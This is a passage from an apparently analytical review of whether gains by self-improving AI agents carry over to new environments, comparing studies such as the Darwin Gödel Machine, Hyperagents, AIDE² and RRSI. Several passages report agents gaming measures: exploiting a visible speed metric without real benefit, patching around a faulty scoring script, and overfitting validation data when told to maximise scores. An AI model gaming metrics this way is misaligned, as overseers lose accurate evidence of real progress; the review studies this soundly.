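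REUSE cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero, but this did not produce a noticeably better classifier. Taking the best candidate in each round gave almost the same final gain, 7.04 points, and overstated it by less than half a point. The false acceptances did little lasting damage here, but they would matter more if each one could introduce a safety problem or if the history of accepted changes were used as the evidence of progress.

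REUSE also differs from the other methods in more than its acceptance rule. It first screened changes on a separate set of 20,000 development examples. In ten further runs with the same settings, it used the 2,000 test examples only about four times per run. Another experiment better isolates the effect of the final test. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and weakened the screening to let more bad changes through. Without the final test, the loop accepted six false improvements in ten runs. With it, the loop accepted 47 changes, none of them false, and rejected all nine that did not help.

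REUSE is also supposed to certify a minimum total improvement. In the ten further runs, that minimum averaged 0.74 points, while the measured improvement was 6.38. The guarantee is therefore much better at showing that some improvement took place than how much.

### What the guarantee covers

Sun and colleagues define improvement relative to $Q$, the distribution the test tasks come from. The guarantee is that a change raises average performance on $Q$, not on other distributions, so it protects against task overfitting but not environment overfitting. If $Q$ consists of repairs to Python projects, a change that exploits something peculiar to those repairs counts as a real improvement by this definition, and REUSE should accept it.

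$Q$ could cover a whole population of environments, but the guarantee requires the test tasks to be independent draws from $Q$. Drawing 1,000 tasks from each of two environments would not meet that condition, because tasks in the same environment share the same environment effect.

The experiments used a single dataset, Covertype, for the runs with 2,000 and 10,000 test examples and for the 50,000 unseen examples. The mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the experiments, but the claim that REUSE sacrifices almost no progress does. The loop tuned a classifier, while the language model that proposed the changes stayed the same. Sun and colleagues describe tests on coding agents as a next step.

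Those tests could be expensive. By their formula, if two agents differ on 20% of tasks, the smallest gain a 200-task benchmark can reliably detect is roughly 10 points on the first test and 14 on the fourth, after two acceptances. With 2,000 tasks, these figures fall to about 3 and 4.5 points, but at the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of $350 for 60 tasks, scoring one agent would cost about $11,700.

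### The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

Image classification offers a good empirical objection to the worry about reusing tasks. Researchers tuned classifiers on the same few test sets for years, and when others checked for overfitting, they found very little.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes new test sets for two popular collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But their ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. This is evidence against years of tuning on the old images as the cause of the drop, because later models should then have kept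 less of their advantage on the new ones.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides evidence from many more datasets. Participants see their scores on a public part of the test set during a competition, and a private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions. It found little sign of overfitting, which typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point even among the best submissions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) expresses deep surprise at these findings.

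*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) argues that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, although some of its examples were selected for having the largest gaps between public and private scores. A competition on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, offers an example closer to a self-improvement loop. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one.

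### Whether automated search is different

An automated loop can try more candidates than a person and can adapt to details a person would ignore. But it may also choose from the same familiar methods people use. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with research agents built on Anthropic's Claude. The agents developed models for eight datasets, including images, text and census records, in runs of up to several hundred rounds. They saw their scores on a validation set but not its contents.

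The agents did not overfit on any of the eight datasets. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had one agent summarise each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), which leaves little room for details about thousands of validation examples. They then gave the summary to a new agent with no access to the validation set. The new agent came within 5% of the original performance, or beat it, for 38 of 41 strategies.

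The result changed when the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise their validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. For some datasets, the researchers also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. New agents working from short summaries could not reproduce these false gains.

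The ImageNet and Kaggle findings therefore seem to carry over to automated search when the improver sees only scores and the test set is large. Self-improvement loops often meet neither condition. Their improvers commonly read full records of failed tasks, and their benchmarks have tens or hundreds of tasks, whereas Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, and several of the exceptions they found had very small test sets.

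The difference in size greatly affects what developers can guarantee. When the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, Bertran and colleagues could put an upper limit on the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy. With 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, their general formula gives a maximum gap of 4.7 points at the seventh improvement, with 95% confidence across the run. For 200 tasks, the same formula gives about 23 points. The actual gap would probably be much smaller, but a developer with 200 tasks would need other evidence to show that.

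Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret does not remove the risk of overfitting. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) states that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged that entrants could have overfitted to those tasks without seeing them.

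Most of these studies compare random samples of the same data, so even if they found no task overfitting at all, they would not have tested for environment overfitting. In one of the Kaggle exceptions, a competition on decoding brain activity, the organisers instead split the recordings by person. The test set's recordings, about 4,000 in total, came from only seven people, and the public scores were a poor guide to the private ones. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that differences between datasets may be a more pressing problem than reusing test sets.

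The ImageNet experiment supports the same conclusion. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the fall in accuracy to small differences in how people had selected the images, and scores returned almost to their original level when they kept only the easiest new images. The models' relative gains did carry over to the new test set, which is encouraging. But that set deliberately copied the old one's categories, source of photographs and scoring, whereas an agent that moves from repairing Python projects to shopping on a website faces a much larger change.

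## What tests in other environments have found

Several research groups have improved an agent in one environment and then tested it in another. Their results give both the home gain, $g(s, s)$, in the environment $s$ that guided the changes, and the away gain, $g(s, e)$, in a different environment $e$.

### Transfer within coding

After the Darwin Gödel Machine's two runs, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the model, the benchmark and the programming language.

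The scaffold from the SWE-bench run was tested with other models in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the search had used.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Final scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | +30.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | +10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | +40.5 |

The improvements do not depend on the quirks of one model, since they helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than the original model. But the test still used SWE-bench, and presumably the same 200 tasks as the search, so a change that suited only those tasks would help the new models too.

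Testing each agent on the other run's benchmark is a better test. The agent from the SWE-bench run gained 30.0 points on SWE-bench and 14.7 on Polyglot. The agent from the Polyglot run gained 16.5 points on Polyglot and 4.5 on SWE-bench.

The agent that practised on SWE-bench improved almost as much on Polyglot as the agent that had practised on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent gained only 15% as much on SWE-bench as the SWE-bench agent, which gained 30 points. One plausible reason is that agents working on large projects benefit more from better tools for viewing and editing files, which also help with small exercises. An agent that practises on single-file exercises has less need to develop those tools.

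The smaller gain in the other environment may also be partly luck. Scores of 24.5% and 20.0% correspond to 49 and 40 tasks out of 200. If the two agents' results differed on 31 tasks, for example, with one agent solving 20 of them and the other 11, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

For the language test, Zhang and colleagues ran the search on Polyglot's Python exercises alone. The resulting agent was slightly better at Python than the agent from the run on all six languages, but worse at the other five. It still did far better in those five than either the starting agent or Aider's own assistant.

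These tests make it hard to dismiss the gains as overfitting to particular tasks, but every one of them is about programming.

### An improver that worked in a new domain

*Hyperagents* includes a test in environments that differ much more from the original one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran their program, which combines a task agent and a meta agent (the improver), for 100 iterations on two kinds of work at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics reward design, it writes the scoring rule that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. They ran each method five times and reported medians.

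In the domains where the agent was improved, its accuracy at reviewing unseen papers rose from 0% to 71%, but the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. One version in the system's records accepted 94% of the papers and judged 52% of all the papers correctly, so the final agent's advantage over guessing is probably closer to 20 points than to 71. A reviewer that other researchers had built by hand scored 63%. In robotics, the search had used only walking, and the score on a new goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible, rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

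Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested the improved programs in a new domain, where the task was to grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems and match the grades of human experts. As task agents, without further changes, the programs had a median score of 0%, the same as the starting agent.

Each improved meta agent was frozen and given 50 iterations to produce task agents for grading. The best task agents had a median score of 63%, compared with 0% for the original meta agent over the same number of iterations. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand for the same two source domains also scored 0%. An improver that is effective in its source domains can therefore be of no use in another.

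Chen and colleagues' objection was that this experiment moved both agents together. The test added in the November 2026 version moves them separately.

| Moved to the new domain | Median gain after 50 iterations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 | 0 to 56 |
| Meta agent only | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 | 54 to 63 |

This largely answers the criticism. The search with neither agent moved and the search with only the meta agent moved start from the same task agent and run for the same number of iterations, so only the improver differs. That is a swap test, except that one improver may spend more money per iteration than the other. The task agent may still have helped occasionally. Its interval reaches 56 points, so at least one of the five runs gained that much.

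It is less clear how good the improver has become, because the starting task agent again scored zero for producing answers in the wrong format. Fixing the format alone produces a large gain, before the agent has learned anything about grading proofs. When the whole system improved itself for 200 iterations, it reached 64% starting from the transferred programs and 61% starting from the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred improvements saved time but did not clearly lead to a better final result.

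In the other experiment, a transferred meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a hand-built grader that already worked. After 200 iterations, its score had risen from 67% to 70% on the test tasks and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark. A gain of 3 or 4 points over a working grader is useful, but it is much smaller than 62 points. The experiment didn't include a run of the original meta agent from ProofAutoGrader, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the transfer.

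The paper's claim is limited in similar ways. The main experiments kept the tasks, the scoring procedure and the rule for choosing parents fixed. The developers also note that hiding the test tasks does not stop an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the training score. They have shown that an improver developed on two kinds of work can speed up improvement on a third, but not that the agent it produces for one kind of work is better at another.

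### Research agents and a single weather model

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an improved agent itself carries over to other environments. It describes AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI to improve a research agent. The research agent repeatedly edits a piece of code to raise a measurable score within a fixed budget. A second agent rewrites the research agent, and the system keeps a rewrite if it does better on hidden data from a set of selection tasks. These tasks involve training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for hard optimisation problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

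In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average score on the selection tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the versions from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that had not been used in the search.

| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Runs per task |
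|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | optimisation problems from programming contests | 10 | 10 |
| MLE-Bench | machine-learning competitions from Kaggle | 22 | 3 |
| FML-Bench | improving the code of machine-learning research projects | 18 | 3 |
| WeatherBench 2 | improving a physics-based weather model | 1 | 3 |

Both versions beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. The final version, from step 85, also matched or beat the engineers' agent on each, although the earlier version was better on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. This is stronger evidence than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests, because the same agent improved in several environments and was compared with a good human-built agent.

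Srikanth and colleagues point out that the first three benchmarks belong to the same families as the selection tasks. Only WeatherBench 2 tests the agent in a field that was missing from the search. In every run on that benchmark, both improved versions found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods, with almost identical gains. The starting agent and the engineers' agent each found something comparable in at most one of three runs.

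This is good evidence that the improved agents reliably solve that particular problem. But for a claim about unfamiliar scientific fields, it is still only one environment ($k = 1$). The external tests also covered only one lineage of agents, from the main AIDE² run, and left out two other complete runs that kept two and four rewrites.

Two changes to the agent give some reason to expect wider benefits, because neither depends on the subject of the research. The starting agent put its entire history into every prompt, whereas the final one uses a short summary. This made its prompts about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench and over 40 times shorter on WeatherBench 2, which leaves more of a fixed budget for trying ideas. The final agent also switches strategies when one stops producing gains.

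The final agent also contains a patch for a fault in one selection task, where the scoring script marked every test case as failed if any single case crashed. The patch can raise the agent's score on the selection tasks, but it won't help in an environment without the fault.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for a side effect by asking the agents to write faster code for graphics processors while showing them only how fast each piece ran in isolation. They then put the code into real training programs to see whether the speedup remained. The starting agent exploited the visible measure without producing the intended benefit in 21 of 38 cases (55%), compared with 12 (32%) for the final agent and 15 (39%) for the engineers' agent. The improvement over the starting agent is encouraging because the search didn't include this kind of work either, but the final agent did better than the engineers'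 agent by only three cases.

### Lessons that mostly stayed at home

Training on business tasks produced a more mixed pattern. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of ten tasks that share a simulated business, with five for learning and five for testing. The right answers depend on company rules that a model could not know in advance, such as when a firm's invoices expire. The agent studies the five learning tasks and writes a file of lessons, which a fresh copy of the agent then uses in the test.

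The experiment compared two ways of learning. In the "fewshot" condition, the agent saw the correct answers and worked out how someone could have reached them. In the "reflect" condition, it attempted the tasks, saw only its scores, and revised its lessons over three rounds.

To test whether lessons transfer between areas, Zhou and colleagues picked one group at random from each of three areas: managing customer relations, enterprise resource planning (such as purchasing and stock) and finance. They tested the lessons from each group on all three groups, which gave nine results for each way of learning.

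With fewshot, lessons always raised the agent's score in the environment they came from, and the same lessons always did worse in other environments. They lowered the score in five of the six tests elsewhere, by as much as 5.0 points when the agent used its finance lessons for resource planning. With reflect, lessons raised the score in three of the six tests elsewhere, and the largest loss was 1.0 point. Lessons from customer relations raised the score by 2.6 points in customer relations itself and by 5.9 in finance, and lessons from resource planning raised it by 6.6 points in resource planning itself and by 6.5 in finance.

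Zhou and colleagues liken fewshot to training a model on correct answers, and reflect to reinforcement learning. A simpler explanation may be that an agent with the answers can write down one company's rules in detail, and those rules are wrong for the next company. An agent that sees only scores may record more about how to search a database or lay out an answer. This explanation would fit the results, but the experiment does not isolate the reason.

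The individual results are weak evidence. Each method has nine results, each based on five test tasks run three times each, and all results in the same target area share one starting score. Both of the large away gains were in finance, so if the starting score there was low by chance, it would have inflated both.

The way the benchmark was built also favoured fewshot in the home area. Zhou and colleagues accepted a group of tasks only if fewshot had raised an agent's score on it by roughly 10 to 30 points in a trial, and they set no such condition for reflect. This selection makes the difference in home gains less informative, but it does not explain why the fewshot lessons did harm in other areas.

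Liu and colleagues found the clearest losses. They used reinforcement learning to change the weights of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training it in one environment at a time and testing it in the others. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The environments were the simulated household ALFWorld, the shopping site WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. The table shows the changes in success rate, in percentage points.

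| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| WebShop | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

Every agent improved in its home environment and got worse in the other three. Every agent still had a positive average gain across the four environments when they were weighted equally (about 10 points for the ALFWorld agent), so by that measure every agent became "better in general". If the home environment is left out, all four agents' averages are negative.

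Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment from a second starting model, without SciWorld. Of its six away results, four were losses of between 5 and 19 points and two were gains of 0.3 and 1.5 points. Altogether, 16 of the 18 away results were losses. (The paper is inconsistent about the two results for ALFWorld training tested on WebShop, but the alternative figures would make both losses larger.)

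How much an agent lost depended partly on what its model had already been trained on. Of the two starting models, the one in the table had been trained on recorded runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, and the other had not. Training on Sokoban then lowered the better-prepared model's WebShop score by 4.3 points and the other's by 19.4. But the recordings included no Sokoban runs, and in the two cases where the less-prepared model improved slightly on Sokoban, the better-prepared one lost 4 or 5 points.

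The researchers also reduced the damage by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw in training, such as a monitor in the household showing a shopping page. This raised the average away score in all six settings where they tried it, but mostly by helping agents keep abilities they already had. 14 of the 15 away scores remained below the starting model's. The exception was an agent trained on WebShop, which scored 3.9 points above the starting model on ALFWorld.

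These results may not hold for larger models or for training on many environments at once. But they show that an agent can improve a lot in the environment it was trained on while getting worse in almost all the others, even when scores are averaged over three seeds.

### When new tasks could not tell the methods apart

An agent can get worse at some tasks even when its weights stay the same. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the model Qwen3.7-Max rewrote the scaffold of an agent built on GLM-5.2. The agent's score on search tasks rose from 18.0 to 38.3, but its score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. Its overall score still rose by 4.7 points.

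*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of methods that rewrite scaffolds. The paper's own method tries to stop an improvement loop from overfitting. It limits how many edits a candidate can combine, with a stricter limit in later rounds. A critic rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers, and other rules remove unproductive parts and require larger gains from candidates that cost more to run.

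Xia and colleagues ran RRSI and four earlier methods on Harvey LAB, a benchmark in which agents prepare legal documents. All five methods started from the same scaffold and frozen model, Claude Opus 4.8, and could test the same number of candidates. The final agents then attempted 40 new legal tasks and three other benchmarks of professional work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents. The table shows their gains in points.

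| Method | Legal tasks used in the search | New legal tasks | Average of the three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

A developer who tested only on new legal tasks would conclude that all five methods worked about equally well. On the other benchmarks, two of the five made the agent worse and one made no difference. Testing on new legal tasks could not reveal this environment overfitting. RRSI improved the agent least on the legal tasks and by far the most on the other benchmarks.

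RRSI's advantage seems to come from its restrictions. Without them, the same loop gained 3.4 points on the legal tasks used in the search but only 0.6 on the three other benchmarks. It also used 3.80 million tokens per attempt, compared with RRSI's 2.42 million. The starting agent used only 1.56 million, so some of RRSI's gain comes from doing more work on each task.

The same pattern appeared in two other domains, where Xia and colleagues ran RRSI separately.

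| Domain | Improved on | Home gain | Tested on | Away gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +6.0 | SWE-bench Verified | +1.8 |
| Professional work | Harvey LAB | +1.1 | JobBench | +4.7 |
| | | | GDPval | +3.5 |
| | | | APEX-Agents | +3.7 |
| Engineering design | EngDesign | +4.9 | Frontier-Eng | +4.3 |

In a repeat of the coding experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's gain in its home environment more than doubled, to 14.1 points, while its gain in other environments rose only from 1.8 to 2.2. The size of an agent's gain in its home environment is evidently a poor guide to its gain elsewhere.

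Some of the gains on other professional-work benchmarks could come from a shared grader. Gemini 3.5 Flash grades the work on Harvey LAB and APEX-Agents and provides half of the score on JobBench, so an agent that learned to produce work this model rates highly would score better on all three. But scores also rose on GDPval, which uses a panel of three other models. The gains on the engineering benchmarks are harder to explain by a shared grader because those benchmarks use simulators instead of model judges.

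Most of the individual gains are modest compared with the likely noise. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is about nine tasks out of 500. GDPval has 185 tasks, and on a test of that size the difference between two agents has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points. The consistency of the results is more convincing, since five gains out of five would happen by chance only one time in 32 if gains and losses were equally likely. (The three results in professional work share an agent, so they aren't fully independent.)

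RRSI worked in three domains, but Xia and colleagues produced a separate agent in each. They did not test the legal agent on coding, or the coding agent on engineering. Success in three domains therefore supports a claim about the method, as it does for other methods rerun in each environment. Each agent was tested in new environments only within its own broad domain, though the move from legal documents to other kinds of office work is fairly large.

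### Which changes travelled, and how far

The table counts a domain as new if it is clearly different from the work that guided the changes to that agent.

| Study | Home gain | Away gain | New domains for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, from SWE-bench | +30.0 points | +14.7 points | none |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, from Polyglot | +16.5 points | +4.5 points | none |
| Hyperagents, task agent | 0% to 71% on paper review | none | one |
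| Hyperagents, improver | not measured separately | 62 points after 50 iterations, against 0 for the original | one |
| AIDE² | 0.703 to 0.778 | gains on four benchmarks | one, with a single task |
| GDPevo, fewshot | gains in all three areas | losses in five of six tests | two related areas |
| GDPevo, reflect | gains in all three areas | gains in three of six tests | two related areas |
| Reinforcement learning in one environment | +20 to +61 points | losses in 16 of 18 tests | two or three |
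| RRSI | +1.1 to +6.0 points | +1.8 to +4.7 points | none |

The changes that transferred best to other environments improved how an agent works, through better tools for editing files, shorter summaries of past attempts, and ways of deciding what to try next. In Hyperagents, the transferred improvers had developed a memory of earlier results and a way of tracking which changes had helped. These are useful for many kinds of task, and their developers could often explain why.

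The changes that transferred poorly tended to contain more details specific to the environment where they were developed. Lessons based on one company's answers hurt performance at other companies, and the Hyperagents task agents were useless for grading mathematics until an improver had adapted them. RRSI's advantage over the unrestricted loop also supports this, because much of what its rules remove is specific to a benchmark or unnecessary.

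Changing the weights did worst, but only one of these studies tried it, with a small model trained in one environment at a time. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and scoring methods, so they can't show that changes to weights generally transfer less well than changes to scaffolds.

The two studies with the most tests in different settings, GDPevo and the reinforcement learning study, also found the most losses. The more favourable studies mostly tested agents in settings similar to the original ones. When researchers ran improved agents in a new domain without further adaptation, they found few gains. AIDE² succeeded with one weather model, GDPevo's reflect lessons helped in three of six tests in related areas of business, and the reinforcement learning study found three gains, none larger than 3.9 points.

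## Whether one or two environments can be enough

Few researchers have tested an improved agent in a domain unlike the one where it improved. A defender of narrow testing can reply that there are other reasons to expect a gain to carry over. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, agents are made of code, and people can often read a change and see why it works.

### The argument from a common factor

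AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The argument built on this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Across models, scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated.
2. The correlation exists because one general ability lies behind all the scores.
3. A self-improving agent that raises its score on one benchmark has gained more of this ability.
4. It will therefore do better on other benchmarks too.

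There is good evidence for the first premise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though another passage on the same page swaps these two figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance.

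Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this pattern to give each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in the index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

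$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability.

If a self-improving agent's gain were only a rise in $C$, this formula would predict its gains elsewhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results allow a rough check. The agent that improved itself on SWE-bench went from 20.0% to 50.0%. If Polyglot has the same slope, the same rise in $C$ should raise the starting agent's Polyglot score from 14.2% to about 40%.

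| Agent improved on | Tested on | Starting score | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 39.8% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 40.1% | 24.5% |

Both predictions get the direction right but are too high, by 11 and 16 points. Allowing the two benchmarks different slopes can't fix this, because Polyglot's slope would have to be about 0.65 times SWE-bench's to match the first result and about 3.8 times to match the second. Selection probably inflated the home scores somewhat, which could explain part of the shortfall.

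The third premise is the weak point. The correlations come from comparing different models, and models differ in size, training data and amount of training, which affect almost every benchmark at once. A scaffold change alters none of these. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on practically any benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the main factor explained 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024. The later group has just four models, so the fall is only suggestive.

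The second premise is also uncertain. Krakauer points out that a factor can summarise a set of scores without causing them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" one, developers work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. The article finds a smaller second factor that roughly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which do well on agent tasks but less well on vision and advanced maths. It treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question. In a contingent world, an agent that has practised only on SWE-bench has worked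 on only one of its abilities.

A scaffold also doesn't improve every model by the same amount. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how closely model rankings from two scaffolds would match if both ran the same models on the same tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The correlation that matters for self-improvement is between gains in different environments, across many different changes to an agent. If it were 0.73, and gains had an average of zero and the same spread in every environment, a true gain of 20 points in one environment would predict a gain of about 15 in another. But the correlation could be much lower. In the legal experiment by Xia and colleagues, the correlation between five methods' gains on the tasks used in the search and their average gains on three other benchmarks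 works out to −0.14. Leaving out RRSI, the method with restrictions against overfitting, raises it to 0.81. Five methods are too few for a useful estimate, but such a large difference suggests that the correlation depends heavily on what kinds of changes a method allows.

The common factor is therefore a reason to expect some gain on a second, similar benchmark, but not a gain of any particular size. It is a poor reason to rely on a single benchmark, even when comparing models. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index value. Ho and colleagues used the index to predict the length of task each model could complete, measured in human working time. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length. The median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted less accurately than guessing the average for every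 model.

### Coding as a general skill

Zhang and colleagues think coding benchmarks are special for a different reason. They assume that a better programmer is also better at modifying itself. They add that Python can express any computation, so an agent that writes Python could in principle build any scaffold. A supporter of narrow testing can go further and say that an agent good at changing itself can adapt to any other kind of work.

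In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept this reasoning for coding but not for other domains such as poetry. Their poetry example is about whether another skill carries over to coding, while the argument for narrow testing assumes that coding skill carries over to everything else. But the reason behind the example applies in both directions. To improve itself, an agent has to analyse its failures, think of a helpful change, and write the code for it. Programming practice mostly develops the last skill. An excellent programmer could make any change to a poetry-writing scaffold and still be unable to tell which poems were bad.

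The results from outside coding fit this explanation. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the original Darwin Gödel Machine on paper review and robotics reward design, its median test score was zero in both. After they rewrote by hand the part that tells the agent what to change, the medians rose to 59% on paper review and 0.348 on robotics reward design. Both versions could write code, but only the second had useful instructions about what to write. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that most existing self-improving agents similarly depend on fixed procedures that people designed.

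A more direct test would have an improver that had practised on coding develop a paper-review agent, and compare it with the starting improver. The main experiments in the two papers don't include this comparison. The improvers transferred to mathematics grading had practised on paper review and robotics.

The argument therefore extends a coding result to one more programming task, editing the agent's own scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control run gives some support for that extension. Whether the agent becomes better at reviewing papers or serving customers is a separate question.

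### Predicting from how a change works

Two agents could both go from 20% to 35% on SWE-bench through different changes. One might have written itself a better file editor, like the one the Darwin Gödel Machine produced. The other might keep a memory of which approaches passed or failed and read it before each new task. Their gains would be equal, but the changes would probably help in different environments.

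| New environment | Better file editor | Memory of past results |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to large Java projects | likely gain | gain if tasks come in a series and resemble each other |
| Short exercises in a single file | small gain | gain if the same mistakes recur |
| Shopping on a website | none, as there are no files to edit | gain if the agent learns which purchases were right |
| Unrelated tasks with no feedback | gain only if they involve long files | none, or a loss if old lessons mislead |

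These predictions come from knowing how each change works, which we can't learn from the two equal scores. This is probably the best argument for relying on a few environments, and philosophers of science have studied its difficulties.

Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls one of them the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in a new setting, people need to know a lot about that setting, and if they knew enough, they would not need to extrapolate. Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the process where the two settings are likely to differ. For the file editor, a developer could read twenty logs from the new environment and check whether the agent edits long files, whether it fails because it rewrites them whole, and whether it uses the new tool when it can. This takes much less work than running a full benchmark.

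Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), emphasise support factors, the other conditions a cause needs in order to work. One of their examples is a nutrition programme that taught mothers to feed their children better. It succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but did little in Bangladesh, where husbands often bought the food and mothers-in-law often controlled how the family shared it.

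The memory also needs support factors, namely tasks that resemble earlier ones, reliable feedback, and a model that makes good use of its notes. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave agents seven practice mazes before a final one, and the effect of practice varied with the model and its reasoning setting. Practice lowered the scores of agents built on GPT-5.5. It raised the scores of agents built on the newer GPT-5.6-sol at one reasoning setting, but had small and mixed effects at a higher setting.

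Even a change that looks general may help only in some environments. Rodionov also added a short instruction that encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then reminded it of its goal and let it continue. The instruction doesn't mention any particular kind of task. It raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games with unstated rules, and helped in seven of eight comparisons on mazes. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the changes were small and went in both directions. The agents also used more computation in the games, which may explain part of the benefit there.

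*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports a stricter test, with predictions recorded before the experiment began. It compared three scaffolds across five models on questions for a general assistant. One prediction was that the choice of scaffold would change scores by at least 10 points, and for one model the difference was as large as 28. But the scaffold that plans before executing did not have its predicted advantage on tasks that involve reading files. The prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds also failed.

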